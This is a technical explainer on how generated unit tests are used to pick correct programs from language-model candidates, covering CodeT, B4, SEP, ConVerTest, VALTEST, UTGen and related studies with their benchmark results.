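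In CodeT, one model writes many candidates for a task, typically 100, and several hundred tests. The system runs every candidate on every test and records the results in a pass matrix, a table with 1 where a candidate passes and 0 where it fails. The B4 paper by Chen and colleagues has a small example, for the task of returning the sum of two numbers:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (wrong) | Test 5 (wrong) | Tests passed |
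|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Program 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Program 3 (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Program 4 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The judge has only the ones and zeros, not the labels. If it chooses the program with the most passes, it picks program 3, which gets two of its four passes from wrong tests.

CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group and the tests it passes form a consensus set, and the set's score is the number of programs times the number of tests. The set with programs 1 and 2 scores 2 × 3 = 6, program 3's set scores 1 × 4 = 4, and program 4's set scores 1 × 2 = 2. CodeT therefore correctly picks program 1 or 2.

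Each factor makes up for a weakness in the other. A program that happens to match some wrong tests may pass many tests, but few other programs will behave the same way. Programs that always return nothing form a large group, but they pass few tests. When the researchers grouped the same programs by their outputs alone, the trivial ones ended up together in large groups, which is a problem for output voting.

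In practice, CodeT uses the square root of the number of programs, because its developers thought that passing more tests should matter more than agreeing with more programs. This makes the scores in the example 4.2, 4 and 2, so the correct pair only just wins.

In 2022, a single program from code-davinci-002, then OpenAI's best Codex model, solved 47.0% of HumanEval problems. CodeT raised this to 65.8% by choosing among 100 programs. Scoring groups by their number of programs alone gave 55.9%, and scoring them by their number of tests alone gave 58.4%. With the weaker code-cushman-001, counting tests alone gave 29.9%, worse than the 33.5% from a single program, while CodeT gave 44.5%.

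CodeT did much better with better tests. It solved 36.7% of the problems when CodeGen wrote both the programs and the tests, and 47.7% when code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for the same programs.

### From a rule of thumb to a probability

Multiplying two counts is a rule of thumb. B4 instead looks for the guess about which programs and tests are correct that best explains the whole pass matrix. The calculation uses the four probabilities from the first section and three assumptions:

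1. All correct programs pass the same tests, and a test is correct exactly when those programs pass it.
2. Whether one program or test is correct is independent of whether any other is.
3. Whether a program passes a test depends only on whether that program and that test are correct.

Let *x* be a guess about which programs are correct, *y* a guess about which tests are, and *E* the pass matrix. Bayes' rule then gives

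$$P(x, y \mid E) \propto P(E \mid x, y)\,P(x)\,P(y)$$

With *N* programs and *M* tests there are $2^{N+M}$ guesses, or 512 in the small example. The first assumption rules out most of them. If program 1 is correct, its row shows which tests are correct, and every program with a different row must be wrong. B4 also treats programs with identical rows alike, since nothing in the matrix distinguishes them. That leaves one guess for each consensus set, or three in the example.

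For each guess, B4 counts the programs ($n_x$) and tests ($n_y$) that the guess takes to be correct. It then looks at the programs that the guess takes to be wrong. They have $e_1$ results on supposedly correct tests, of which $n_1$ are passes, and $e_0$ results on supposedly wrong tests, of which $n_0$ are passes. If the four probabilities were known, the guess would have a probability proportional to

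$$c^{n_x}(1-c)^{N-n_x}\; t^{n_y}(1-t)^{M-n_y}\; \theta_1^{n_1}(1-\theta_1)^{e_1-n_1}\; \theta_0^{n_0}(1-\theta_0)^{e_0-n_0}$$

The supposedly correct programs add no factor for their results, because the guess already determines every one of them.

The judge doesn't know *c*, *t*, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_0$, so B4 averages over their possible values. It weights the values with Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that makes each average easy to calculate. The result is a Beta function:

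$$B(a,b) = \int_0^1 \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\,d\theta$$

Four unknown probabilities give four Beta functions, hence the name:

$$\text{score} = B(n_1+1,\; e_1-n_1+1)\cdot B(n_0+1,\; e_0-n_0+\beta_0)\cdot B(n_x+\alpha,\; N-n_x+1)\cdot B(n_y+\alpha,\; M-n_y+1)$$

The two settings are prior beliefs. A large $\beta_0$ assumes that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and a large $\alpha$ favors guesses with many correct programs and tests. All values of $\theta_1$ are treated as equally likely in advance. Chen and colleagues checked both $\theta$ values on HumanEval with five models and found that $\theta_0$ was close to zero on most problems, while $\theta_1$ was spread fairly evenly.

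With both settings at 10, the example gives these scores:

| Supposedly correct | $n_x$ | $n_y$ | Passes on correct tests ($n_1$ of $e_1$) | Passes on wrong tests ($n_0$ of $e_0$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1.20 × 10⁻¹² |
| Program 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Program 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 9 | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Only the ratios between the scores matter. If one of these three guesses is right, the correct pair has a probability of about 91%.

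The pair scores highest mainly because the first guess accounts for two whole rows of the matrix, which leaves only ten results to chance, while each of the other guesses leaves 15. The first Beta function alone favors the pair over program 3 by 86 to 1, and the other three functions reduce this to about 10 to 1. CodeT also rewards programs for agreeing, but in B4 the reward follows from the probabilities.

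The settings in the main experiments are harder to interpret as beliefs. They set $\alpha$ to 1,000, which literally means expecting 99.9% of programs to be correct, even on problems where most are wrong. The high value serves to reward large groups. The B4 paper proves that the error in its probabilities is limited by how far the assumed distributions are from the true ones, but this guarantees little when an assumed distribution is so far off.

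### What happens as the number of candidates grows

The same model of right and wrong programs also shows when the simpler rules work. Counting the tests each program passes becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, but unreliable as the number of wrong programs grows, because each wrong program could score well by luck.

The default values from the first section show how quickly this happens. Suppose nine of 30 tests are correct, $\theta_1$ is 0.4 and $\theta_0$ is 0.1. A correct program passes nine tests, while a wrong one passes 5.7 on average and has a 3.5% chance of passing more than nine. The chance that at least one wrong candidate passes more tests than every correct program is about 24% with eight wrong candidates and 94% with 80. Generating more candidates therefore makes the choice worse, even if the share of correct ones stays the same.

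CodeT has the opposite tendency. As the number of candidates grows, each group settles at a fixed share of them. Let *c* be the share of correct programs and $\theta'$ the share in some wrong group, and let $n_y$ and $n'_y$ be the numbers of tests that the two groups pass. With enough candidates, CodeT almost always ranks the correct group above the wrong one if

$$c\,n_y > \theta'\,n'_y$$

and almost never does if the inequality points the other way.

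If wrong programs err independently, this condition is very easy to meet. In the example with 30 tests, a wrong group could win only if fewer than about one candidate in 9,000 were correct, because two independent wrong programs hardly ever produce the same row of 30 results. But real models repeat their mistakes, which makes $\theta'$ much larger.

Chen and colleagues confirmed these tendencies in simulations. They then tried the rules on real programs and tests, with 100 candidates per problem on HumanEval and MBPP (another set of short Python problems) and 50 on APPS (a collection from coding websites). The table shows how often each rule chose a correct program, with $\beta_0$ at 100,000. It covers only problems for which the model wrote both correct and wrong programs, since the choice makes no difference on the others.

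| Model and benchmark | Random choice | Most tests passed | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 32.5% | 28.6% | 44.8% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| Codex, HumanEval | 39.2% | 57.8% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval | 65.3% | 58.2% | 80.4% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Codex, MBPP | 55.1% | 70.5% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Codex, APPS competition problems | 7.9% | 16.8% | 3.1% | 17.3% | 25.2% |

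In two of these rows, counting passes was worse than choosing at random. Across all the combinations tested, B4's success rate was on average 7.5% higher than CodeT's in relative terms, and 12% higher on problems where fewer than half of the candidates were correct. The largest gain, 50%, came on the hardest APPS problems.

When correct programs are rare they form small groups, so CodeT has to score them mostly by the number of tests they pass. B4 also uses the tests that a group fails. If many other programs pass those tests, the group can be correct only if many wrong programs pass wrong tests, which B4 treats as unlikely.

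B4 didn't win everywhere, as the DeepSeek-Coder row shows. The paper also defines CodeT's score with the number of programs rather than its square root. If the researchers ran CodeT that way, part of B4's lead may come from comparing it with a weaker version of CodeT.

### Programs that share a misreading

On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 wrote a correct program but CodeT ranked a wrong group first. Chen and colleagues, who developed CodeT, examined these cases by hand. They attributed about 20% to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task.

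One of the ambiguous problems, `sort_array`, asks for a copy of a list, sorted in ascending order "if the sum( first index value, last index value) is odd" and in descending order if it is even. The intended sum adds only the first and last values, but some candidates added every value in the list. For the list 1, 1, 2, the intended sum is 3, which is odd, but the full sum is 4, so the two readings sort the list in opposite directions.

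Four candidates with the wrong reading formed a group that passed 138 tests, and three correct candidates formed a group that passed 158. Multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the group's size gives the wrong group 276 and the correct one 274. A fourth correct candidate would have reversed their order. The other 93 candidates were in lower-ranked groups, so a majority didn't decide the result.

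The CodeT paper gives enough numbers to compare the two groups in five other cases:

| Problem | Correct group: programs, tests | Wrong group: programs, tests | CodeT score, correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `below_threshold` | 61, 218 | 30, 226 | 1,703 and 1,238 |
| `below_zero` | 79, 248 | 6, 255 | 2,204 and 625 |
| `remove_vowels` | 31, 170 | 41, 147 | 947 and 941 |
| `sort_array` | 3, 158 | 4, 138 | 274 and 276 |
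| `prime_length` | 9, 222 | 20, 205 | 666 and 917 |
| `minSubArraySum` | 7, 96 | 16, 102 | 254 and 408 |

In the first two rows, the wrong group passes more tests, but the correct group wins because it has more programs. On `remove_vowels`, where 41 programs don't handle capital letters, the correct group wins by passing more tests, but only because the score uses the square root of the number of programs. The plain product would be 5,270 for the correct group and 6,027 for the wrong one.

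The last three rows break CodeT's assumption that wrong programs are varied and rarely agree. They also break B4's third assumption. If two programs add up the whole list in `sort_array`, the results of one predict the results of the other, even when we already know that both are wrong. The B4 paper acknowledges that similar errors can make results depend on each other and leaves the problem to future work.

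On `minSubArraySum`, which asks for the smallest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list, the wrong group has more programs and passes more tests. The researchers note that the model tends to write both programs and tests from the same misunderstanding, so B4 can't rely on a small $\theta_0$ either.

A better formula can't fully solve this, because if a misreading produces the larger group and matching tests, the pass matrix can be identical to one from a task where that reading is correct. The judge needs information from outside the matrix to tell the two cases apart.

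### Partial agreement between programs

CodeT and B4 both put two programs in different groups if they differ on even one test. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* that this is too strict. They treat the existing rules as different ways of estimating the probability that a program is correct. One way uses the probability that the model writes another program that behaves the same, and another uses the probability that it writes a test suite the program passes. CodeT multiplies estimates of these two probabilities.

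Either kind of estimate can be hard or soft. A hard estimate of agreement counts two programs as alike only if their results match on every test, while a soft one uses the share of tests on which they match. Hard and soft counts of passes apply the two scoring rules from the first section to each suite, with the hard count requiring a program to pass every test and the soft count using the share it passes.

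Hard estimates are noisy because a single mismatch puts two similar programs in different groups, even though it barely changes their average agreement. Menet and colleagues prove that with *m* suites, the soft estimate's signal-to-noise ratio (its squared mean divided by its variance) is at least $m^2$ times the hard estimate's, or at least 100 times for ten suites.

A high ratio doesn't by itself mean better choices, since an estimate that gave every program the same score would have no noise. Hard counts of passes ranked the programs slightly more accurately overall, but soft counts more often put a correct program first, which is what matters when the judge has to pick one.

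The effect appears with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 143 quantum programming tasks, with ten programs and ten test suites per task. A random program was correct 42.0% of the time. Choosing by the hard count of passes was correct 48.5% of the time, and choosing by the soft count 54.1%. CodeT improved from 51.3% to 54.1% when the researchers replaced its groups with partial agreement. Soft CodeT did no better than the soft count, so looking at the other programs added nothing here. Softness didn't help when the rule used only the agreement between programs, which gave 47.7% in the hard version and 47.1% in the soft one.

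The soft count also matched or beat B4 on three sets of tasks. With programs and tests from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, it chose correctly on 63.2% of the quantum tasks, compared with 60.6% for B4. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of tasks that use many software libraries, it scored 35.4% and B4 scored 33.2%. Both scored about 25% on LeetCode puzzles.

B4's theory helps explain this result. With only ten candidates, few wrong programs can score well by luck, and ten suites supply plenty of tests. The result is a good reason to start with the share of tests passed when there are few candidates, but it doesn't show that the same rule would work best with 100 candidates.

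Running every program on every suite is slow. In one experiment with ten of each, it took 21.5 hours, while the model took 12.7 hours to write them all.

Menet and colleagues also studied models that can revise their programs and tests after seeing the results. They compared ten rounds of revision using the model's own tests with ten rounds using the benchmark's tests. Qwen3-235B's scores were 30.7 percentage points lower with its own tests on BigCodeBench-Hard and 16.1 points lower on the quantum tasks, but almost the same on LeetCode, where the descriptions usually include worked examples.

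The researchers attribute the gap to ambiguity in the descriptions, which running code can't resolve. Part of it must also come from how well a model reads the descriptions and writes tests, because GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1, given the same descriptions, hardly improved with their own tests even on LeetCode. Clearer descriptions did help Qwen3-235B, whose gain from revision rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points after the researchers added a plain-language account of the expected behavior to the quantum tasks, with examples where available.

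A judge may be able to detect an ambiguous task by checking how often the model's later programs behave differently. This method gave estimates of 27.1 and 11.7 points for the gaps of 30.7 and 16.1. It can't detect a misreading that all the programs share, which may be one reason both estimates are too low. Menet and colleagues suggest asking the user for clarification when the estimate is high.

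### Using the examples in the task

Many task descriptions include an example with its correct output, which gives the judge a reliable test. The CodeT experiments removed such examples to avoid leaking real tests, but a separate experiment added one back and discarded every candidate that failed it. On CodeContests, the harder set, with 1,000 candidates per problem, this filter alone solved 9.9% of problems, compared with 3.2% for CodeT alone, which uses only generated tests, and 9.6% for the two together. On the introductory APPS problems, the combination did best, solving 49.6%, compared with 43.6% for the filter alone and 47.3% for CodeT alone.

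Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, build on this filter and use no generated tests at all. Their method, SEP, works as follows:

1. Discard every candidate that fails an example in the task description.
2. Compare each remaining candidate with one program from each existing group.
3. Search for a valid input on which the two programs behave differently. If the search finds none within its time limit, put the candidate in that group.
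4. If the candidate differs from every group, start a new one.
5. Choose a program from the largest group.

The search uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out the conditions the input must meet for the program to take each path. A solver then looks for an input that meets these conditions and makes the two programs' outputs differ. In one task, the program must find the largest product of any non-empty selection from a list of numbers. All ten candidates passed the examples, but the search found that for the list 0, 0, −1, one returned 0 and another returned 1. The search ended with four groups, the largest of which contained seven programs, all correct.

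Cho and colleagues compared SEP with CodeT on seven open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of problems solved with ten candidates per problem.

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| SEP without the examples | 78.1% | 60.7% |
| SEP | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Perfect choice | 87.3% | 70.4% |

CodeT still helps these newer models, but it achieves only about a third of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring. SEP achieves about 60%.

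All of SEP's lead over CodeT comes from the examples. Without them, SEP does slightly worse than CodeT, even though it can search for inputs that no generated test covers. The description of the CodeT baseline doesn't mention filtering with the examples, so a fairer comparison would give CodeT the same ones.

SEP required less computation than CodeT. On HumanEval+, its comparisons took an average of 21 minutes per model on an ordinary processor, while writing CodeT's tests took 3.1 hours on a high-end graphics chip. But two of the seven models accounted for about 90% of that test-writing time, and for most of the others, writing the tests took about as long as SEP's comparisons.

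Filtering with the examples helps because it removes programs that share a mistake before they can form a large group. Without the filter, the largest group consisted mostly of wrong programs in 64 cases on HumanEval+ and 151 on LiveCodeBench. With it, the numbers fell to 35 and 78. Whether an example eliminates programs that misread the task depends on its input. In `sort_array`, the list 1, 1, 2 would eliminate the four programs that add up every value. The list 1, 2, 2 would not, because the sum of all its values and the sum of its first and last values are both odd.

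## Filtering tests before they score: ConVerTest

CodeT and B4 leave wrong tests in the pass matrix and try to outweigh them. A filter deletes suspect tests first, and the judge then scores candidates on what remains. With a reference solution this is simple, because the judge can delete every test that the reference fails. ConVerTest, which *Consistency Meets Verification* introduced in February 2026, does without one. It has three steps:

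1. **Write tests.** The model first writes stubs, which are tests with an input and a function call but no expected output. It then completes each stub several times, and the system keeps the most common completion, ignoring differences such as variable names.
2. **Write programs.** The model drafts a program, lists questions about it (such as whether it handles an empty list), answers them, and revises the program if the answers reveal a fault. Repeating this gives a set of candidate programs.
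3. **Compare them.** The system runs every program on every test and picks the best program with CodeT's agreement score. It then deletes every test that this program fails.

The stubs are meant to keep the tests varied, because a model that has to invent an input and work out its output at the same time may pick easy inputs.

At the end of step 3, as in AceCoder's filter, one model-written program determines which tests survive. ConVerTest chooses that program more carefully, but a bug in it does the same harm. The questions in step 2 may not help, since a model that has misread the task can misread it again when answering them. The self-tests in VerifierBench similarly confirmed what the agent already believed.

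### What the filter kept and discarded

The experiments used three models and two sets of Python problems, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP. LBPP has 161 problems written to be harder than the older benchmarks. A test counted as valid if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. The last three columns of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and problems | Valid, written in one step | Valid after voting | Valid after the filter | Tests discarded | Valid tests among them | Wrong tests that survived |
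|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench-Hard | 62% | 76% | 91% | 525 of 2,187 | 150 | 30% |
| Gemma (12B), BigCodeBench-Hard | 35% | 51% | 90% | 1,030 of 2,097 | 110 | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini, BigCodeBench-Hard | 61% | 72% | 86% | 640 of 3,109 | 110 | 40% |
| Qwen3-Coder, LBPP | 54% | 73% | 88% | 640 of 2,788 | 140 | 35% |
| Gemma (12B), LBPP | 38% | 53% | 84% | 1,290 of 2,938 | 170 | 20% |
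| GPT-5 mini, LBPP | 70% | 77% | 84% | 360 of 3,019 | 90 | 60% |

The filter discarded about 4,500 of 16,138 tests in total, and roughly one in six of the discarded tests was valid. It kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests in each row.

GPT-5 mini started with the best tests on LBPP, yet about 60% of its wrong tests got through the filter (last column). This may be because a better model makes fewer careless mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining errors are misreadings that also appear in its programs. Some of these tests may also follow a reasonable reading of an ambiguous description that differs from the one used in the reference solution.

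Gemma's result on BigCodeBench-Hard is surprisingly good. Half of its tests were wrong after voting, but using programs from the same small model removed about 90% of the wrong ones. The paper doesn't report how often the chosen program was correct, which would help explain the result.

The filter lowered line coverage (the share of a program's lines that the tests run) and mutation score (the share of small deliberate bugs that the tests catch) by at most two percentage points each. But these averages can hide the loss of a difficult test, because the LBPP suites had about 18 tests per problem and a line counts as covered if any one of them runs it.

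The valid tests most at risk are those that expose a bug in the chosen program, which are also the tests that matter most to a judge. Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from *a* to *b*, including both ends, and the chosen program wrongly returns 0 when *a* equals *b*. The filter keeps the ordinary tests but deletes the correct test that expects 1 for the inputs 4 and 4, so that test can no longer expose the same bug in any candidate.

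### What each step adds

Most of the gain in validity comes from step 3, the agreement filter. When the researchers used this filter with tests written in one step and unchecked programs, 86% of Qwen3-Coder's remaining tests on BigCodeBench-Hard were valid, compared with 91% for the full method. On LBPP, 89% were valid, compared with 88% for the full method.

The first two steps matter more for coverage. With the filter alone, GPT-5 mini's tests on LBPP covered 65% of lines and had a mutation score of 42%. The full method raised these to 91% and 65%.

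Having the model check its draft programs has little effect on how many wrong tests survive. Without this check, the share of valid tests in the final suites fell by at most three percentage points, and in one case rose by one. But the filter discarded more valid tests, because the unchecked programs failed more of them. For Qwen3-Coder on LBPP, it discarded 19% of valid tests without the check, compared with 7% with it.

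Voting on completions raised validity by 3 to 13 points over completing each stub once. After filtering, the advantage was only 0 to 3 points, so the two steps mostly catch the same errors.

### VALTEST: discarding tests the model was unsure of

ConVerTest has to write and run a set of programs before it can reject a test, whereas VALTEST needs only the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words as it wrote the test. *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues, 2024) bases VALTEST on the observation that a model tends to be less certain when it writes a wrong expected output.

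A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one it spreads probability over several possibilities. VALTEST takes the five likeliest and computes their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{n=1}^{5} p_n \log p_n$$

The entropy is close to zero if one token has nearly all the probability, and higher if several are plausible. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o wrote tests for a function that finds the largest amount of water a container can hold. The entropy was 0.1 for a correct expected output of 24, but 1.3 and 2 for two wrong expected outputs.

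VALTEST summarizes the entropies of the input and of the expected output with five statistics each, such as the mean and maximum, and gives these to a classifier. The classifier learns from tests that researchers labeled by running them on known solutions. A classifier trained on different datasets did about as well, so those solutions can come from other tasks. VALTEST therefore needs no solution to a new task and runs no code for it.

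The table averages the results for four models, the strongest of which were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

| Problems | Valid before | Valid after | Valid tests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 76% | 88% | 30% |
| LeetCode | 62% | 87% | 39% |
| MBPP | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| TestEval | 52% | 70% | 43% |

On average, VALTEST loses 43% of the valid tests, while ConVerTest loses 4% to 11%. The models and problems differ, and neither paper compares the two methods directly. Still, the larger loss makes sense because a model can be unsure of a correct answer, especially one that takes a long calculation, and VALTEST can't distinguish this from a mistake.

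VALTEST caught 345 of the 522 wrong tests that GPT-4o wrote for HumanEval, or 66%. It did worst on tests that got rounding wrong, catching 6 of 16. It also has trouble when a description leaves something out. For example, one task asks for the number of vowels in a word, and GPT-4o wrote a test that expects 0 for an empty string. The reference solution crashes on that input, so the test counted as wrong, but VALTEST kept it because it doesn't conflict with the description. This is hardly the filter's fault, since either the input isn't allowed, which the description doesn't say, or the reference solution has a bug.

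VALTEST also keeps the three highest-scoring tests for a function when fewer than three reach its threshold. This prevents empty suites, but if every test generated for a function is based on a misreading of the task, the suite will still contain three wrong tests.

Reflexion, a coding agent that revises its programs after seeing test results, solved 56% of BigCodeBench problems with unfiltered tests and 67.5% with tests that VALTEST had filtered. Keeping only the first few tests written for each function gave 63.5%, about two-thirds of the same gain, so part of the benefit may come from using fewer tests.

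### UTGen and UTDebug: harder tests, and a way to undo their damage

A filter can also discourage difficult tests indirectly, because the easiest way to write a valid test is to pick an easy input. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, using 170 faulty programs that already passed 50% to 95% of their benchmark's tests. A useful test needs a correct expected output and an input that exposes the remaining bug. The table shows how often tests from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters met each condition.

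| How the model wrote the test | Input exposes the bug | Expected output is correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the task description | 26% | 57% | 14% |
| Asked to break the faulty program | 40% | 41% | 15% |
| Asked to break it, after UTGen training | 42% | 58% | 20% |

Asking for harder tests produced better inputs but worse expected outputs, so the share of useful tests hardly changed. UTGen trains the model to produce both good inputs and correct outputs. The model first corrupts correct programs and looks for inputs on which the original and corrupted versions give different outputs. The original program supplies the expected outputs, and the model writes out the reasoning that leads to them. The model then trains on these examples. With UTGen, 35% of the tests from a 32-billion-parameter model were useful, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, a much larger model, without the training.

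Most of these tests are still not useful, so Prasad and colleagues built UTDebug to limit the damage the tests do when a model repairs programs. The first of its two safeguards is a vote. The model works out the expected output eight times, and UTDebug drops the test unless at least four of the answers agree.

This removes unreliable answers but also difficult tests. Assuming independent attempts, the correct answer almost always gets its four votes if each attempt is right 90% of the time, but it gets them in 64% of cases if each attempt is right half the time, and in only 19% if each is right 30% of the time. A wrong answer that the model gives consistently passes the vote easily.

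The second safeguard can undo bad edits. UTDebug shows the model one failing test and lets it change the program, but keeps the change only if the program then passes more of the generated tests, of which there are usually three. Suppose the counting program is correct but one of its three tests wrongly expects 0 for the input 4 and 4, so the program passes only the other two. If the model changes the program to leave out one end of every range, the program passes the wrong test but fails the other two, and UTDebug restores the original. If the model instead adds a special case that returns 0 whenever *a* equals *b*, the program passes all three tests, so UTDebug keeps the edit even though the program is now wrong.

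Both safeguards helped. With UTGen's tests, the 7-billion-parameter model repaired 37.5% of 325 faulty programs. The rate fell to 34.4% when edits could not be undone and to 26.2% without the vote. With easier tests written from the description alone, removing the vote lowered the repair rate by only 4 points, so the vote matters most when the inputs are hard. The comparison doesn't show how many correct tests the vote dropped, because it removed the vote and the discarding of tests together.

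A judge can't use UTGen exactly as Prasad and colleagues did in their debugging experiments. They told the model that the program was incorrect and asked for a valid test that breaks it. If the candidate is correct, no such test exists, and any test it fails is wrong. To choose among ten candidates, they reduce this risk by generating three tests for each and running every candidate on all of them. On HumanEval+, this method chose a correct program 88.0% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a single attempt.

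### Copying the program's output into the test

The filters so far are meant to remove wrong tests without treating the candidate as correct. Some test generators do treat it as correct, and when a test fails, they change the test until it passes.

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MutGen, a system that writes Java tests to catch deliberately introduced bugs. If a test expects one value and the program returns another, the model is instructed to replace the expected value with the returned one. The error message template labels the program's output "correct_value". If a true-or-false check fails, the model swaps "true" for "false" or the reverse. These rules, and others for errors such as duplicate names, repair about half of MutGen's failing tests.

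Here is what the first rule does to a counting program that leaves out one end of the range:

```python
def count_between(a, b):
    return b - a

assert count_between(3, 7) == 5   # correct test: fails, because the program returns 4
assert count_between(3, 7) == 4   # "repaired" test: passes
```

The original test had found the bug. The repaired test passes the buggy program and fails any correct one, which makes it toxic.

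*Judging Is Not Enumerating* also repairs test suites by replacing the expected output, but it copies the value from a trusted reference solution. Here the value comes from the candidate itself, so the candidate can hardly fail.

The rule did no such harm in MutGen's experiments, where the programs were benchmark solutions and their outputs were presumably right. It also suits regression tests. But MutGen's mutation scores, about 89% on both datasets, are weak evidence that the tests could judge an unknown program. The scores measure whether the tests detect changes in the program's behaviour, and a test that expects 4 will fail when the output changes from 4 to 5, even if 5 is the correct output.

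Another way to get better expected outputs is to look for evidence of what the program should do. *CITYWALK* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a system for C++ tests, searches a project's documentation and the code that calls a method, and shows both to the model. But the model still sees the method's own code, which can mislead it before any test has run.

### Writing the test after reading the code

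If a model reads `return b - a` before writing a test, it may write one that expects 4 for the inputs 3 and 7. This is the same toxic test as before, but no failure occurs to warn of the problem.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this effect. On HumanEval, 80.4% of the tests the models wrote were correct when they saw the task description and a correct program, but only 57.1% were when the program was incorrect. On 41 tasks from real projects, the tests detected 13.5% of bugs when the models had seen correct code and 7.1% when they had seen buggy code.

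To estimate how often the models had been misled, Huang and colleagues also counted the tests that passed on the incorrect program. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) object in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* that most such tests are correct, because a buggy program behaves correctly on most inputs. In their data, about 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy version also passed on the fixed one. They therefore count a test as misguided only if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and as effective if it does the reverse.

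The study used 318 Java methods with real bugs, each in a buggy and a fixed version, and 11 models, two of them both with and without reasoning. One method is supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, even if Java stores them as different types. The buggy version returns false whenever the types differ. After reading that version, a model wrote a test that passes only if "abc" stored as one type is unequal to "abc" stored as another.

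| What the model saw | Effective tests | Misguided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 8.51% | 0.46% |
| Buggy code | 2.98% | 3.84% |
| Buggy code and a description of it | 3.17% | 3.80% |
| The description only | 4.50% | 2.69% |
| A description written after looking for bugs | 4.98% | 1.91% |
| Neither code nor description | 2.52% | 1.62% |

Models that read the buggy code wrote more tests that expected the buggy behavior than tests that caught it. The first row is only for comparison, since a judge that had the fixed code wouldn't need the tests.

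Even when a test failed, the failure was poor evidence of a bug. About 16% of the tests written from buggy code failed on both the buggy and the fixed version, more than five times the share that found the bug. A judge that rejected the buggy program because of one of these tests would be right only by luck, since it would reject the fixed version too.

Stronger models may not solve this. Models that wrote a higher share of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write a higher share of misguided tests from buggy code (a correlation of 0.72). Reasoning models wrote more misguided tests than other models (4.6% versus 2.9%), probably because a model that is better at interpreting code also reproduces its behaviour more accurately, including the bug.

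Zhao and colleagues propose having the model describe what the method is meant to do, then write the tests from that description with the code hidden. As the table shows, adding the description while leaving the code visible made little difference. Hiding the code without supplying a description reduced misguided tests the most, but the model had to guess what the method should do, and a smaller share of its tests were effective. Even so, those tests exposed bugs in an average of 55 methods, compared with 45 when the model saw the buggy code and 73 when it saw only the description.

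A description generated from buggy code can preserve the bug. Zhao and colleagues had people check 318 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after looking for bugs. Of these, 198 described the correct behaviour and 48 preserved the bug. Those 48 accounted for 24 of the 43 methods that still had a misguided test. A judge usually already has a task description that doesn't come from the candidate, so it can write its tests from that before it reads the program.

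## Classifying each failure: catching tests at Meta

Some of a model's tests will fail correct programs, however carefully it writes them. A judge can examine each failure and try to work out what caused it. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for changes to Meta's own software. When an engineer proposes a change, the system writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new code. It then estimates whether each failure reveals a real bug, so that the engineer can fix it before the change takes effect.

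Most judges have only a task description and a candidate. Meta's system also has the old version of the code, which is already in use. A test with a broken script will usually fail on the old version too, so requiring tests to pass on it removes most tests with broken scripts, though the remaining tests may still be wrong.

### Weak and strong catches

Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) set out the theory behind the system in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. A hardening test passes on the current version of a program and guards it against later mistakes, while a catching test fails on a new version. Every such failure is a weak catch, but only a failure caused by a bug in the new version is a strong catch.

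Comparing two versions adds another possible explanation for a failure. The engineer may have changed the behaviour on purpose, so a test that was correct for the old version may now be out of date. The table shows four ways a test of `count_between`, which counts the whole numbers from *a* to *b*, can pass on the old version and fail on the new one. The input is always 3 and 7.

| Old result, which the test expects | New result | Purpose of the change | What the failure means |
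|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Make the function faster | Strong catch: the change introduced a bug |
| 5 | 4 | Stop counting the upper end | False alarm: the engineer wanted this |
| 4 | 5 | Count both ends, as documented | False alarm: the test had copied an old bug |
| 4 | 3 | Make the function faster | Strong catch, although the test's expected value is also wrong |

Harman and colleagues consider tests in the third row the most misleading, because they pass while the bug is there and fail when someone fixes it.

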